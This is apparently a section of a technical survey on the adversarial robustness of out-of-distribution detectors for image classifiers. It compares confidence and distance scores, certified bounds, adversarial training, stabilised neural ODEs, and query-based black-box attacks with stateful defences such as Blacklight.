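A test should also cover attacks in both directions. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, point out that detectors such as ODIN, which adjust the input in one direction before scoring it, can resist one kind of attack and remain vulnerable to the other. Their own detector scores many noisy copies of an image, then combines the median score with a measure of how much the scores vary. They argue that this resists gradient attacks because the calculation uses no gradients, but an attacker can still compute the gradient of the underlying score on each noisy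 copy and average the results, much as Carlini and Wagner did against dropout.

### Requiring an input to pass both tests

A defender can use both scores and accept an input only if it passes each test. With the thresholds unchanged, this can't make it easier to get a bad input accepted. Every perturbation that evades the pair also evades each detector alone, so

$$\rho_{\text{both}}(x) \ge \max\left\{\rho_{\text{conf}}(x),\, \rho_{\text{dist}}(x)\right\}$$

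The two sides are equal if the smallest perturbation that evades the harder test also evades the easier one. This happens in the two-class plane used earlier, with class means at $(-2,0)$ and $(2,0)$. The table gives the shortest move in feature space.

| Start and goal | Confidence | Mahalanobis | Both, same thresholds | Both, 5% false positives in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier at (2, 6), get accepted | 0 | 3.55 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
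| Normal input at (−2, 0), get mislabelled and accepted | 2.43 | 2.00 | 2.43 | 2.24 |

With the original thresholds, the pair is as hard to evade as the better detector in each row, but it rejects nearly 9% of legitimate inputs because each detector raises some false alarms of its own. Loosening both thresholds brings that rate back to about 5% (last column), but makes the pair slightly easier to evade than the better detector in each row. For the outlier, the pair is still much harder to evade than the confidence detector alone, but for the normal input it is only about 12% harder to evade than the Mahalanobis detector alone. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's goal may still prefer the pair.

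An attacker who wants to cause false alarms only needs to make an input fail one of the two tests, so the pair is only as robust as its weaker member. Azizmalayeri and colleagues' results suggest that adding the ordinary Mahalanobis distance could make this attack considerably easier.

Averaging scores, as Fort did with two networks, has no such guarantee in either direction. A very normal score from one detector can offset a suspicious score from the other, so an input that would fail one test may still pass on the average.

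How much harder it is to evade both tests than one depends on how much passing one interferes with passing the other. Confidence and distance conflict very little, because moving features towards a class mean lowers the distance and usually raises the confidence too. This is consistent with Borji's finding that one attack could satisfy both MSP and the Mahalanobis distance while keeping the intended label.

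A test of stability seems to conflict more with the attacker's goal. Kalita and Singh's adaptive attack could usually change the label or keep the answer stable, but rarely both. At every weight they tried, their consistency score still ranked the classifier's mistakes on attacked images well, with AUROCs of 79% to 87%, while MSP's ranged from 6% to 50%. A better attack might still achieve both goals.

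## Can a distance detector be made provably or reliably robust?

A distance detector is provably hard to evade if its encoder can't turn a small change in the input into a large change in the features. But this guarantee comes mostly from the encoder, and a confidence score on the same network has a similar one. These guarantees are still weak for natural photographs. Most detectors whose networks were trained to protect them have done worse than chance when researchers attacked both normal and foreign images, and the best reported exception doesn't use a distance as its score.

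### How far a distance can move

If an attacker moves an input's features from $z$ to $z'$, the triangle inequality implies that the distance to any reference point changes by at most $\lVert z'-z\rVert_2$, the length of the move. The same limit applies to the distance to the nearest reference point and to the $k$-th nearest. For example, if $k$ reference points lie within 5 of the old position and the features move by 1, those same $k$ points lie within 6 of the new position.

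An encoder $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if it never stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of $L$:

$$\lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rVert_2 \le L\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

A perturbation $\delta$ can therefore change the score by at most $L\lVert\delta\rVert_2$. If an input has score $s(x)$ and the detector accepts scores up to $\tau$, the smallest perturbation that gets the input accepted satisfies

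$$\rho_s(x) \ge \frac{s(x)-\tau}{L}$$

If the score is 5 and the threshold is 3, an attacker needs a perturbation of at least $2/L$ to evade the detector, which is 2 when $L$ is 1 and 0.02 when $L$ is 100. This is a lower bound on $\rho_s(x)$, so no attack can succeed with a smaller perturbation. Testing the detector with an attack can only give an upper bound.

The Mahalanobis distance has an extra factor because it rescales the features. Take the square root of the squared distance used so far, which doesn't change what the detector accepts as long as the threshold changes to match. If $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, then

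$$\left|\sqrt{M_k(z')}-\sqrt{M_k(z)}\right| \le \frac{\lVert z'-z\rVert_2}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}$$

If $\lambda_{\min}$ is 0.01, a score of 5 and a threshold of 3 guarantee a radius of only $0.2/L$. This small radius doesn't necessarily make the Mahalanobis distance easier to evade, since an input that deviates along the low-variance direction also gets a score ten times as high. When the high score comes from other directions, the bound is too pessimistic because moving along the low-variance direction would hardly lower the score.

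For two of the other distance scores, no single constant bounds the slope everywhere. The relative Mahalanobis distance is a difference of squared distances, so its slope can grow without limit as the features move away from the data. The cosine-based kNN score divides the features by their length, so it is very sensitive to small changes in the features when that length is close to zero. One can still bound the slope of either score over a limited region.

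### The same argument for confidence

The logits are linear functions of the features, so they can't change quickly either. Let $W$ be the length of the longest class weight vector, and $D$ the largest distance between any two of them. With the temperature set to 1, differentiating the scores gives

$$|\Delta E| \le W L\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2, \qquad |\Delta s_{\mathrm{MSP}}| \le \frac{D}{4}\, L\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

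The factor of 1/4 appears because the slope of a softmax probability contains $p_c(1-p_c)$, which is never larger than 1/4.

In the two-class plane used earlier, the weight vectors are $(-2,0)$ and $(2,0)$, so $D$ is 4 and the confidence can rise by at most 1 per unit of movement. A point on the boundary has a confidence of 0.5 and needs 0.85 to pass. By the bound, it must move at least 0.35, and the actual minimum is 0.43.

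Both kinds of score thus have a guarantee of the form "gap divided by sensitivity", and both depend on the same $L$, but they differ in which inputs have a gap. The outlier at $(2,6)$ has a distance of 6 and the threshold is 2.45, so the distance detector will still reject it after any perturbation that moves it less than 3.55 in feature space. The confidence detector accepts that outlier even without a perturbation, so it offers no guarantee there, however small $L$ is. The distance detector, in turn, offers no guarantee for the point on the boundary.

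### Why a small constant is expensive

The simplest way to bound $L$ is to multiply the layers' constants. A ReLU layer never increases distances, but a linear layer can. If each of 20 linear layers stretches distances by at most a factor of 2, the bound is about a million. The network's true constant may be far smaller, but the guarantee can only use a proven bound.

Training can hold each layer's Lipschitz constant near 1, for example by making its weight matrix orthogonal so that it preserves lengths. Khan and colleagues' Lipschitz constraint, which rescued a prototype classifier of digits, is one version of this. Béthune and colleagues went further in 2023 by training a network with a constant of 1 to output the distance to the edge of the normal data directly, so the guarantee applies to the score itself.

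Simply shrinking the features doesn't help. Dividing them all by 10 divides $L$ by 10, but it also divides the gap between the score and the threshold by 10. There is a hard limit too. If some reference image lies at a pixel distance $d_{\mathrm{ref}}$ from the input, their features are at most $L d_{\mathrm{ref}}$ apart, so a nearest-neighbour detector can never guarantee more than

$$\frac{L d_{\mathrm{ref}} - \tau}{L} = d_{\mathrm{ref}} - \frac{\tau}{L}$$

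An encoder with a small $L$ also has less freedom to bring together two pictures of the same thing while pushing apart pictures that differ in only a few pixels. The common test is demanding, since changing every value of a CIFAR image by 8/255 gives a change with an $L_2$ length of 1.74. With $L=1$, the score must therefore be at least 1.74 from the threshold to guarantee that such a change can't move it across.

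### Nearest neighbours without an encoder

A detector that measures distances between raw pixels has no encoder, so $L$ is exactly 1. The guarantee is also exact for a nearest-neighbour distance, because moving the input straight towards its nearest reference point lowers the score as fast as the bound allows. Researchers have proved much more about nearest neighbours in this setting, mostly about whether an attacker can change the *label*.

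Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri showed in 2018 that the robustness of a $k$-nearest-neighbour classifier depends on $k$, the number of neighbours it uses. If 20% of the examples in some region carry the minority label, a minority example will appear arbitrarily close to almost any input there as the training set grows. An ever smaller perturbation is then enough to change the label given by the single nearest neighbour. The same happens with any fixed $k$, because a small cluster of minority examples will eventually appear nearby. The classifier becomes about as robust as the best possible one if $k$ grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{d\,n\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the number of input dimensions.

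For two dimensions and 10,000 examples, that expression is about 430. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 dimensions and 50,000 training images, it is about 41,000, so most of the training set would vote on every image. The theorem gives growth rates without constant factors, so 41,000 isn't a recommended setting, but it gives an idea of how far image data are from the conditions where the theorem helps.

They also proposed a single-neighbour rule that first discards training examples whose labels are doubtful or that lie too close to examples with a different label. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) report in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* that later work proved nearest-neighbour and kernel classifiers can reach the best possible robustness as the data grow, if the training set is pruned in a similar way.

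Khoury and Hadfield-Menell studied a more favourable case, in which each class occupies a thin surface inside a high-dimensional space. The codimension is the number of dimensions left over: a curve in a 3,072-dimensional space has codimension 3,071. Each leftover dimension gives an attacker another way off the surface. A nearest-neighbour rule can handle this. If the classes are at least $\Delta$ apart and every point of a class has a training example of that class within $h$, a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ leaves the input within $h+\varepsilon$ of its own class and at least $\Delta-\varepsilon$ from any other. The label is safe as long as

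$$\varepsilon < \frac{\Delta - h}{2}$$

If the classes are 4 apart and every point in a class has a training example within 1, the rule withstands any perturbation smaller than 1.5. This limit doesn't depend on the codimension. Adversarial training on balls around the data, by contrast, can provably need far more examples, because the balls have to cover the space around the data surface as well as the surface itself.

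The number of examples needed to cover the surface grows with its dimension. Covering a unit square with a grid of spacing 0.1 takes about 100 points, but a 20-dimensional unit cube takes about $10^{20}$. Natural photographs vary in pose, lighting, background and much else, and 50,000 of them are far too few to cover the possibilities.

Zhang and colleagues worked out the best rate that any classifier can guarantee. They measure the extra error under attack, compared with the lowest possible error without one. In their model, the probability of each label varies smoothly with the input, and the conditions of the theorem limit how often the labels are nearly a coin toss. In one simple case, the extra error is of the order

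$$n^{-2/(2+d)} + r$$

where $r$ is the size of the allowed perturbation. Halving the first term takes 4 times as much data in two dimensions, 2,048 times as much in 20, and $2^{1537}$ times as much in 3,072. The second term can remain even when the classifier knows the true distribution, because some inputs lie too close to the boundary.

A local polynomial classifier reaches this rate, but Zhang and colleagues don't claim the same for nearest neighbours. In the same simple case, the classifier has to average over regions whose width is at least of order $\sqrt{r}$ for an attack of size $r$, which is 0.1 when $r$ is 0.01. Robustness therefore requires heavier smoothing, much as it required a large $k$. Zhang and colleagues also prove that in some cases no classifier can have the best rate both on clean data and under attack. The theory assumes that the data fill the whole input space, which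 photographs don't, so the rate for images should be better than the figure of $2^{1537}$ implies.

Pixel distances aren't accurate enough on ordinary images. Two photographs of the same dog, one shifted by a few pixels, can differ more than photographs of different animals against the same background, so a threshold loose enough to accept new normal images will also accept many foreign ones. Detectors usually address this by measuring distances between learned features, but then the constant of 1 that the proofs relied on no longer holds.

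### Certified confidence

A confidence score can come with a guarantee in pixel space without any distance to known data. One method replaces each pixel by a range, say from 0.03 below its value to 0.03 above, and computes the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network could take. This yields a lower limit $l_{jc}$ on every difference between logits, $a_j-a_c$, and hence an upper limit on the confidence:

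$$p_c \le \frac{1}{\sum_j e^{l_{jc}}}$$

With ten classes, if no logit can fall more than 0.5 below the highest, the confidence can't exceed 15.5% anywhere in that range. Training can lower this limit on a set of foreign images.

The method works well when the two kinds of image are very different. A network trained this way on photographs of house numbers had an average confidence of 91.5% on such photographs. On CIFAR-10 images its average confidence was 10.3%, and no change of up to 0.03 per pixel (about 8/255) could raise the average above 14.5%. For an ordinary network, the same calculation gave a limit of 100%, which is no guarantee.

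The training works poorly on harder data. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and a change of only 0.01 per pixel, the strictest version cut the average confidence on normal images to 49.6%. The upper limit on confidence for CIFAR-100 images averaged 46.0%, leaving little room for a threshold between them.

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein found a way to avoid much of this cost. They left the classifier alone and added a second network that estimates the probability $q(x)$ that an input is normal. With $C$ classes, the combined prediction is

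$$p(c \mid x) = q(x)\,p_{\mathrm{clf}}(c \mid x) + \frac{1-q(x)}{C}$$

No classifier can give a class more than 100%, so with $C$ classes the combined confidence is at most $q + (1-q)/C$. If there are ten classes and the second network provably keeps $q$ below 10% around a foreign image, the confidence stays below 19% no matter how unstable the classifier is, so only the small second network needs a certificate.

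Distance-based guarantees can even be the weaker ones. An earlier method fitted Gaussian mixtures to the pixels and came with a proof that confidence stays low within a certain Mahalanobis distance of inputs far from the data. The guarantee was too loose to certify anything useful once that region was converted to a per-pixel limit, even for images of pure noise.

Another guarantee, which applies to any score, comes from adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an input, scoring each copy and taking the median. A perturbation of $L_2$ size $\varepsilon$ can't push that median below the $\Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma)$ quantile of the scores for noisy copies of the unperturbed input, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the new median is no lower than the 31st percentile of those scores.

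Stoica and colleagues built their detector on such medians, with 25 noisy copies and $\sigma = 0.1$. On CIFAR-10, under an attack of up to 8/255 designed to make foreign images look normal, their version of the MSP score had an AUROC of 52.7% without any retraining, compared with 3.8% for the original. The proof doesn't cover an attack of that size, because 1.74 is more than 17 standard deviations of the noise and the quantile is practically zero. The attack also followed the gradient of the original score and didn't account for the averaging, so 52.7% is probably too high.

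All these guarantees are about foreign images getting accepted. The methods that certify low confidence don't stop an attacker from getting a normal image mislabelled or rejected.

### A robust detector contains a robust classifier

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved a limit on how well any detector can prevent mislabelling. A detector is robust on an image at radius $\varepsilon$ if it accepts the clean image with the right label, and either rejects or correctly labels every version within $\varepsilon$ of it. Such a detector can be used to build a classifier that is robust at radius $\varepsilon/2$ without a reject option.

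The classifier runs the detector on its input, $\hat x$, and returns the label if the detector accepts. If the detector rejects, the classifier searches all inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker moved a clean image $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to get $\hat x$. The search will find a point, because $x$ itself lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. Any point the search finds is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$, and so within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Since the detector is robust at radius $\varepsilon$, that point's label is right. The same reasoning explains why a code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

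The search is far too slow to run on a real network, so this classifier is impractical. But it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that data, more than computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers. In 2021 the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without outside data kept about 79% accuracy at 4/255. A claim that a detector reaches 90% at 8/255 would therefore imply a breakthrough in classification, and deserves as much suspicion as a direct claim of that breakthrough.

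Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and 12 failed, including Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector. If that detector's reported results held against every possible attack, they would imply at least 81% robust accuracy at 20/255, while the best classifier reached 59% at half that radius. For Ma and colleagues' LID detector on MNIST, the two figures were 99% and 72%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, which explains the gap without assuming a breakthrough.

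The proof uses only the detector's labels and its decisions to accept or reject, so it applies to distances, confidence scores and any combination of the two. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ yields a slow detector robust at $\varepsilon$. Rejecting inputs therefore lets a defense withstand perturbations about twice as large, unless slow methods turn out to be much better than fast ones. Certified results closely match this factor of two. On CIFAR-10, a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255, while a certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255. At 16/255 and 8/255, respectively, the figures were 32% and 33%.

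The theorem doesn't cover foreign inputs, which have no correct label, so it doesn't limit how hard it can be to get a chest X-ray past a detector built for everyday objects.

In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first rigorous separation theory for detecting adversarial examples. They compare an image's neighbours in feature space with its neighbours after a secret rule has scaled every pixel value and rounded it to a nearby prime number. For example, 0.38 becomes 38, which is rounded to 37 or 41. An attack changes the features a lot, while each rounded pixel either stays the same or jumps to another prime, so the two sets of neighbours should differ.

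Their bounds on the size of these neighbourhoods are upper limits, and the limit is higher for attacked images than for clean ones. A higher limit doesn't force an attacked image to have a larger neighbourhood, so these bounds alone don't stop an attacker from finding one that looks clean. They describe the separation as provable when a perturbation enlarges the neighbourhoods differently in the two spaces, but an adaptive attacker would try to avoid such perturbations. If the guarantee held for every perturbation of a useful size, with good accuracy on clean images, Tramèr's construction would turn the detector into a robust classifier.

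### Training against attacks on the detector

Without a proof, a defender can train the network on attacked images and hope that the robustness carries over to new attacks. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested several such defences in 2022 against changes of up to 8/255 and found that almost all did worse than chance. The original evaluations had allowed changes of only 1/255, or had attacked the classifier but not the detector. The choice of target made a large difference for one defence, OSAD, which had an AUROC of 81.3% when the attack on normal CIFAR-10 images targeted the classifier and 54.4% when it targeted the detector.

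The table shows AUROCs (%) when the attack altered both normal and foreign images. The first number in each cell is with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, and the second is with CIFAR-100.

| Training method | MSP | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 17.4 / 8.5 | 23.2 / 10.8 | 15.1 / 13.6 |
| HAT, a variant that keeps more clean accuracy | 32.5 / 17.6 | 36.9 / 36.3 | 25.8 / 19.1 |
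| OSAD, which adds denoising layers | 15.4 / 5.5 | 23.1 / 21.6 | 12.3 / 14.0 |
| AOE, which adds unaltered outliers | 28.5 / 15.7 | 21.5 / 25.5 | 7.5 / 12.1 |
| ALOE, which adds attacked outliers | 28.7 / 12.7 | 13.2 / 26.4 | 2.2 / 7.8 |

The ordinary Mahalanobis distance beats MSP in eight of the ten comparisons, but its best result is only 36.9%. The attack used just ten steps, so a stronger attack might lower these figures further. Altering both kinds of image is a severe test because it in effect doubles the attacker's budget.

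Ordinary adversarial training doesn't protect a detector well because it doesn't cover foreign inputs. Lyons Keenan and colleagues illustrate this with four small regions in a plane, two holding normal classes and two holding outliers. Training on attacked normal points protected those points, but an attacker could still move outliers across the detector's boundary. Training on attacked outliers protected the outliers but not the normal points. The detector resisted both attacks only when it was trained on both kinds of attacked points.

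Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own method, ATD, takes features from a robustly trained network and feeds them to a discriminator, a small network trained to distinguish normal features from foreign ones. A third network generates artificial foreign features to train the discriminator. ATD uses the discriminator's output as its score, rather than a distance. When both normal and foreign images were attacked, ATD reached 69.3% on CIFAR-10 and 55.3% on CIFAR-100, averaged over eight foreign datasets.

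Later tests made ATD look weaker. Lyons Keenan and colleagues retrained it without the extra images that its feature network had used. With CIFAR-10 as the normal images and the closely similar CIFAR-100 as the foreign ones, its AUROC was 35.0% when both sets were attacked, or 44.7% with the extra images restored. Against MNIST digits it was over 95%, so easy foreign datasets had probably raised the original average. The group's own method, HALO, reached 48.9% against CIFAR-100 with no extra data, which is about chance. When CIFAR-100 supplied the normal images, none of the methods they tested exceeded 50% with both sets attacked.

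Of seven scores tried on one HALO network, the relative Mahalanobis distance came last, at 59.6% with both sides attacked, while the energy score tied for first at 62.7%. HALO's training favours confidence scores, but the choice of score changed the result by only about three points, much less than the training itself did.

### Features that settle into place

Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, report much better results with a detector called AROS. It passes the features through a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), a layer that lets them drift for a fixed time according to a learned rule:

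$$\frac{dz}{dt} = h(z)$$

A point where $h(z)=0$ is an equilibrium, because features that start there stay there. It is stable if features that start close by return to it. By Lyapunov's theory, this holds if every eigenvalue of the matrix of derivatives of $h$ at that point has a negative real part. AROS encourages this during training by making each diagonal entry of the matrix negative and larger in size than the other entries in its row combined. The return to equilibrium is meant to undo an attacker's changes to the features.

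The one-dimensional equation $dz/dt = z - z^3$ shows how this works and where it fails. It has stable equilibria at −1 and 1. Features that start at 0.9 and 1.1 both drift toward 1, and after five units of time the distance between them has shrunk from 0.2 to less than 0.00001. Features that start at −0.1 and 0.1 are also 0.2 apart, but they end up near −1 and 1. Any network that sends normal and foreign inputs to different equilibria must likewise push nearby features apart somewhere between the two groups.

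The finite-time Lyapunov exponent measures this effect. If the exponent at an input is $\lambda$ and the drift lasts for time $T$, the layer stretches tiny changes there by up to $e^{\lambda T}$. In the example, $\lambda$ is 1 around zero, so the factor after five units of time is about 148. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) uses large exponents to find inputs that are vulnerable to attack, and suppresses those exponents during training. The exponent is in effect a local Lipschitz constant, so the question is again how much the encoder stretches small changes.

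Lyapunov stability guarantees only that *some* neighbourhood of the equilibrium is safe, without specifying its size. Training AROS also encourages stability on the training data but doesn't ensure it elsewhere. The drift begins in features that an ordinary adversarially trained network computes from the pixels, and that network has no proven Lipschitz constant. The theory therefore gives AROS no certified radius in pixels.

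AROS's measured results are strong. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the foreign data, its AUROC was 88.2% on unaltered images. It fell to 80.1% when Mirzaei and Mathis attacked both kinds of image at 8/255 with 1,000 steps of PGD and ten random starts, and to 76.4% under a stronger adaptive attack. With the datasets swapped, the three figures were 74.3%, 67.0% and 65.2%. Under the same PGD attack, ATD's AUROC was 37.1% with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and 12.1% with CIFAR-100 as the normal data.

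Most of this comes from the stability training. Replacing it with an ordinary classification loss left the AUROC on clean inputs at 81.4% but cut the AUROC under attack to 17.6%. Without adversarial training of the first network, the AUROC under attack was 56.7%.

AROS scores an input by the probability that a final two-way layer assigns to "foreign", which is much closer to a confidence score than to a distance from known data. It does use distances to create training data, by fitting a Gaussian to the features of each class and sampling low-density points as fake foreign examples.

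Mirzaei and Mathis also tested MSP and the Mahalanobis distance on six kinds of network, attacking both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. This gives a rare comparison of how much the score matters relative to the features. The table gives AUROCs (%) under attack, and the last three networks in it use stability theory.

| Network | CIFAR-10 normal: MSP | CIFAR-10 normal: Mahalanobis | CIFAR-100 normal: MSP | CIFAR-100 normal: Mahalanobis |
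|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 4.3 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Adversarially trained | 16.0 | 25.6 | 10.7 | 15.0 |
| Plain neural ODE | 10.6 | 9.1 | 12.5 | 14.8 |
| LyaDEQ | 56.5 | 56.9 | 48.0 | 53.4 |
| ASODE | 56.3 | 49.5 | 44.9 | 52.0 |
| SODEF | 61.9 | 57.7 | 53.1 | 58.4 |

The Mahalanobis distance has the higher AUROC in nine of the twelve comparisons, but never by more than 10 points. Changing the network raises the AUROC by more than 50 points. On CIFAR-10, MSP has a much higher AUROC on any of the three stabilised networks than the Mahalanobis distance has on an adversarially trained one.

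These gains may partly reflect attacks that failed to find inputs that would evade the detector. A stable layer shrinks small changes, which also shrinks the gradients an attacker needs, and numerical solvers for differential equations can distort those gradients further. *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (2020) raises this possibility for an earlier design.

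*Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (2025) checked for this problem in a related design on MNIST. With changes of up to 0.03, PGD aimed directly at the stabilised network left it 64.9% accurate, while images made to fool an ordinary neural ODE left it 89.3% accurate. If hidden gradients had weakened the direct attack, those images might have lowered the network's accuracy more than the direct attack did. This offers only limited reassurance, because images made for an undefended network are a weak alternative attack and the test covered only the classification of handwritten digits.

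AROS has passed harder tests than most detectors in this literature, since its designers attacked the score itself and used several methods. But nobody outside the original team seems to have retested it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues didn't include it when they compared HALO with six other methods a few months later. A useful retest would attack the score before it is converted to the final probability, because gradients are larger there. It would also try a gradient-free search and adversarial images made against an adversarially trained network with the same encoder.

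## Does hiding the detector or limiting queries preserve the advantage?

Hiding a distance detector gives it little protection if the attacker can still run the network that computes the features. Hiding that network as well stops direct gradient attacks, but some attacks need only the system's answers. These attacks use many similar queries, so defenders have built detectors that store past queries and flag new ones that are too close to them. Such detectors stop ordinary versions of the attacks, but in 2023 adapted versions got past the best-known detectors.

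### Hiding the reference data or the threshold

Most of the attacks described so far, including Sitawarin and Wagner's, assume that the attacker can compute the detector's score, but a real attacker might not be able to. Lee and colleagues' multi-layer detector, for example, depends on the encoder, the class means and covariance at each layer, the weights that combine the layers, and a threshold.

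The means are easy to replace if the attacker has the encoder and some images of the same classes. Suppose the defender estimates a class mean from 5,000 images with 512 features, and the attacker estimates it from 100 others. If both sets come from the same distribution, the squared Mahalanobis distance between the two estimates averages

$$512\left(\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{5000}\right) \approx 5.2$$

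A typical legitimate input has a squared distance of 512 from its class mean, so an error of 5 hardly matters. Estimating the covariance takes more data, since the attacker can't even invert the estimated matrix with fewer than about 520 images in total.

In experiments, hiding the data used to fit the detector has achieved little. The attacks by Borji and by Carlini and Wagner both evaded detectors fitted on data the attacks hadn't used, but both attacks had access to the real encoder.

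Hiding the threshold doesn't help much either. The attacker can aim for the median score of legitimate inputs, which any detector with a false-positive rate below 50% must accept. In the two-class plane, the attacker must then move the outlier at $(2,6)$ by 4.82, instead of the 3.55 needed when the threshold is known. With 512 independent features, the extra distance is smaller, because the median distance is 22.6 and a threshold that accepts 95% of legitimate inputs is 23.8.

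Hiding the detector's existence can work against an attacker who never tests for it. The attack is then oblivious, and the Mahalanobis distance catches some oblivious attacks very well. But a service that openly rejects inputs reveals the detector with its first rejection. A defender could avoid this by quietly passing suspicious inputs to a person.

### Hiding the encoder

An attacker without access to the encoder can train a substitute network, make an image that fools it, and hope the same image fools the target. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, tested how well this changes labels on CIFAR-10. They made adversarial images on one ResNet, changing each pixel by up to 0.05, and submitted them to another. They also tested a network defended by ensemble adversarial training, which trains on attacks made against several other networks.

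| Images submitted | Ordinary network | Defended network |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered (share mislabelled) | 7.8% | 14.6% |
| FGSM, any wrong label | 73.8% | 14.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner, any wrong label | 59.1% | 16.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner, chosen label | 18.8% | 1.0% |

The substitute had the same training data as the ordinary network, which favours the attacker. Even so, fewer than one in five images got the label the attacker chose. On the defended network, the attacks caused hardly more errors than the network made on unaltered images. No detector screened individual images, and adding one could only have lowered the attacker's success.

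Borji's unrecognisable images transferred even less well on complex data. Images made on one ImageNet network kept their label on a second network about 10% of the time, and almost never when the distortion was larger. These images weren't adapted to a detector.

The closest test of evading a neighbour-based detector is Lu, Chen and Yu's transfer attack on local intrinsic dimensionality. The attack often worked on MNIST but mostly failed on CIFAR-10.

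Hiding the encoder might help a distance score more than a confidence score. Attackers often make an image transfer by pushing it deep into the wrong class on the substitute, as Chen and colleagues did with a very high confidence setting. A confidence score accepts such an image, but a distance score may reject it for overshooting the class, and the attacker can't check where its features land in the hidden network. None of these transfer experiments compared the two scores, so this argument is plausible but untested.

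### Attacks that see only the decision

An attacker who can query the real system doesn't have to rely on transfer. Let $\phi(x)$ be 1 if the system mislabels and accepts $x$, and −1 otherwise. The attacker starts with an image for which $\phi$ is 1, such as an ordinary photograph of another class, and gradually moves it towards the image they want to disguise.

The HopSkipJump attack does this in three repeated steps. It first uses binary search between the two images to find the edge of the region where the attack succeeds. It then sends $n$ slightly altered copies of the image at the edge, each shifted by a small amount $\zeta$ in a random direction $u_i$, and computes

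$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\phi(x+\zeta u_i)-\bar\phi\right)u_i$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average answer. The directions that succeeded count positively and the others negatively, so $g$ points roughly into the successful region. The attack takes a step that way, which gives it room to search back towards the original image.

These queries have to be similar to one another. A yes-or-no answer reveals the shape of the boundary only when the query is close to the boundary, and binary search moves successive queries closer together. If the two starting images are 4 apart, the gap is 0.004 after ten halvings. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found in *Blacklight* that HopSkipJump took a median of 957 queries on CIFAR-10 and 12,625 on ImageNet.

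A decision-only attack needs no gradient, so it works on distances, confidence scores and neighbour votes alike. Such an attack exposed the misleading gradients in one of Sitawarin and Wagner's nearest-neighbour defences. Against this kind of attack, neither score can seem harder to evade just because it is hard to differentiate, although a larger $\rho_s(x)$ would still help the defender.

### Storing past queries

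Chen and colleagues proposed detecting an attacker's search for an evasive input. Their stateful detector keeps a history of each account's queries and flags any new query that is too close to earlier ones, whereas an ordinary distance detector rejects inputs that are too far from known data.

Pixel distance would be easy to fool by shifting or rotating the image, so they trained a separate encoder that turns each image into 256 numbers. For an image with encoding $e_i$, an altered copy of it with encoding $e_p$, and two unrelated images with encodings $e_j$ and $e_n$, training minimises

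$$\lVert e_i-e_p\rVert_2^2 + \max\left(0,\; m^2-\lVert e_j-e_n\rVert_2^2\right)$$

The first term pulls the copies together, and the second pushes unrelated images at least $m$ apart. The detector averages the distances from a new query to its 50 nearest neighbours in the history. The threshold is set to flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images when they are submitted in random order. The system cuts off a flagged account's access and clears its history.

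The unmodified attacks still succeeded every time, but they used up one account per detection. The boundary attack, which also sees only labels, needed 14,720 queries and set off 288 detections. A label-only version of NES, which estimates gradients from random samples, needed 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. Both attacks were detected about once every 51 queries, the minimum needed to give the last query 50 neighbours.

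Chen and colleagues then tried disguising the queries, a method they call query blinding. The best version used a neural network trained to produce very different-looking images that keep the same label. It succeeded 76% of the time with 97 detections, or one per 138 queries. It set off only 12 detections when the detector used plain pixel distances instead of a learned encoder. They estimated that an attacker with one account, who avoided each detection by waiting for a 100-hour query history to expire, would need over a year to make one adversarial image.

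They also counted on keeping the similarity encoder secret. An attacker can learn about it only by seeing when accounts get banned, which they calculated reveals about 5.6 bits per account. They expected an attack of this kind to take thousands of accounts.

### Blacklight

Accounts can be cheap, so Li and colleagues designed Blacklight to compare queries across all accounts and reject suspicious ones instead of banning users. Blacklight rounds the pixel values to steps of 50, puts them in one long row, and computes a hash of every run of 20 consecutive values (50 for ImageNet). A hash is a scrambled number that is the same for identical inputs and unrelated for different ones. Blacklight includes a secret random value, the salt, in each hash calculation so that an attacker can't compute the hashes.

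A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 such hashes, and Blacklight keeps the 50 largest as a fingerprint. It rejects a new query if more than 25 of these match the fingerprint of any earlier query. At this threshold, it rejected fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on each of four image datasets. It flagged between 62% and 100% of the queries in each attack, and no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. This result is a little less impressive than it looks, because in 7 of the 20 combinations of attack and dataset, fewer than half the attacks would have finished within that limit even without Blacklight.

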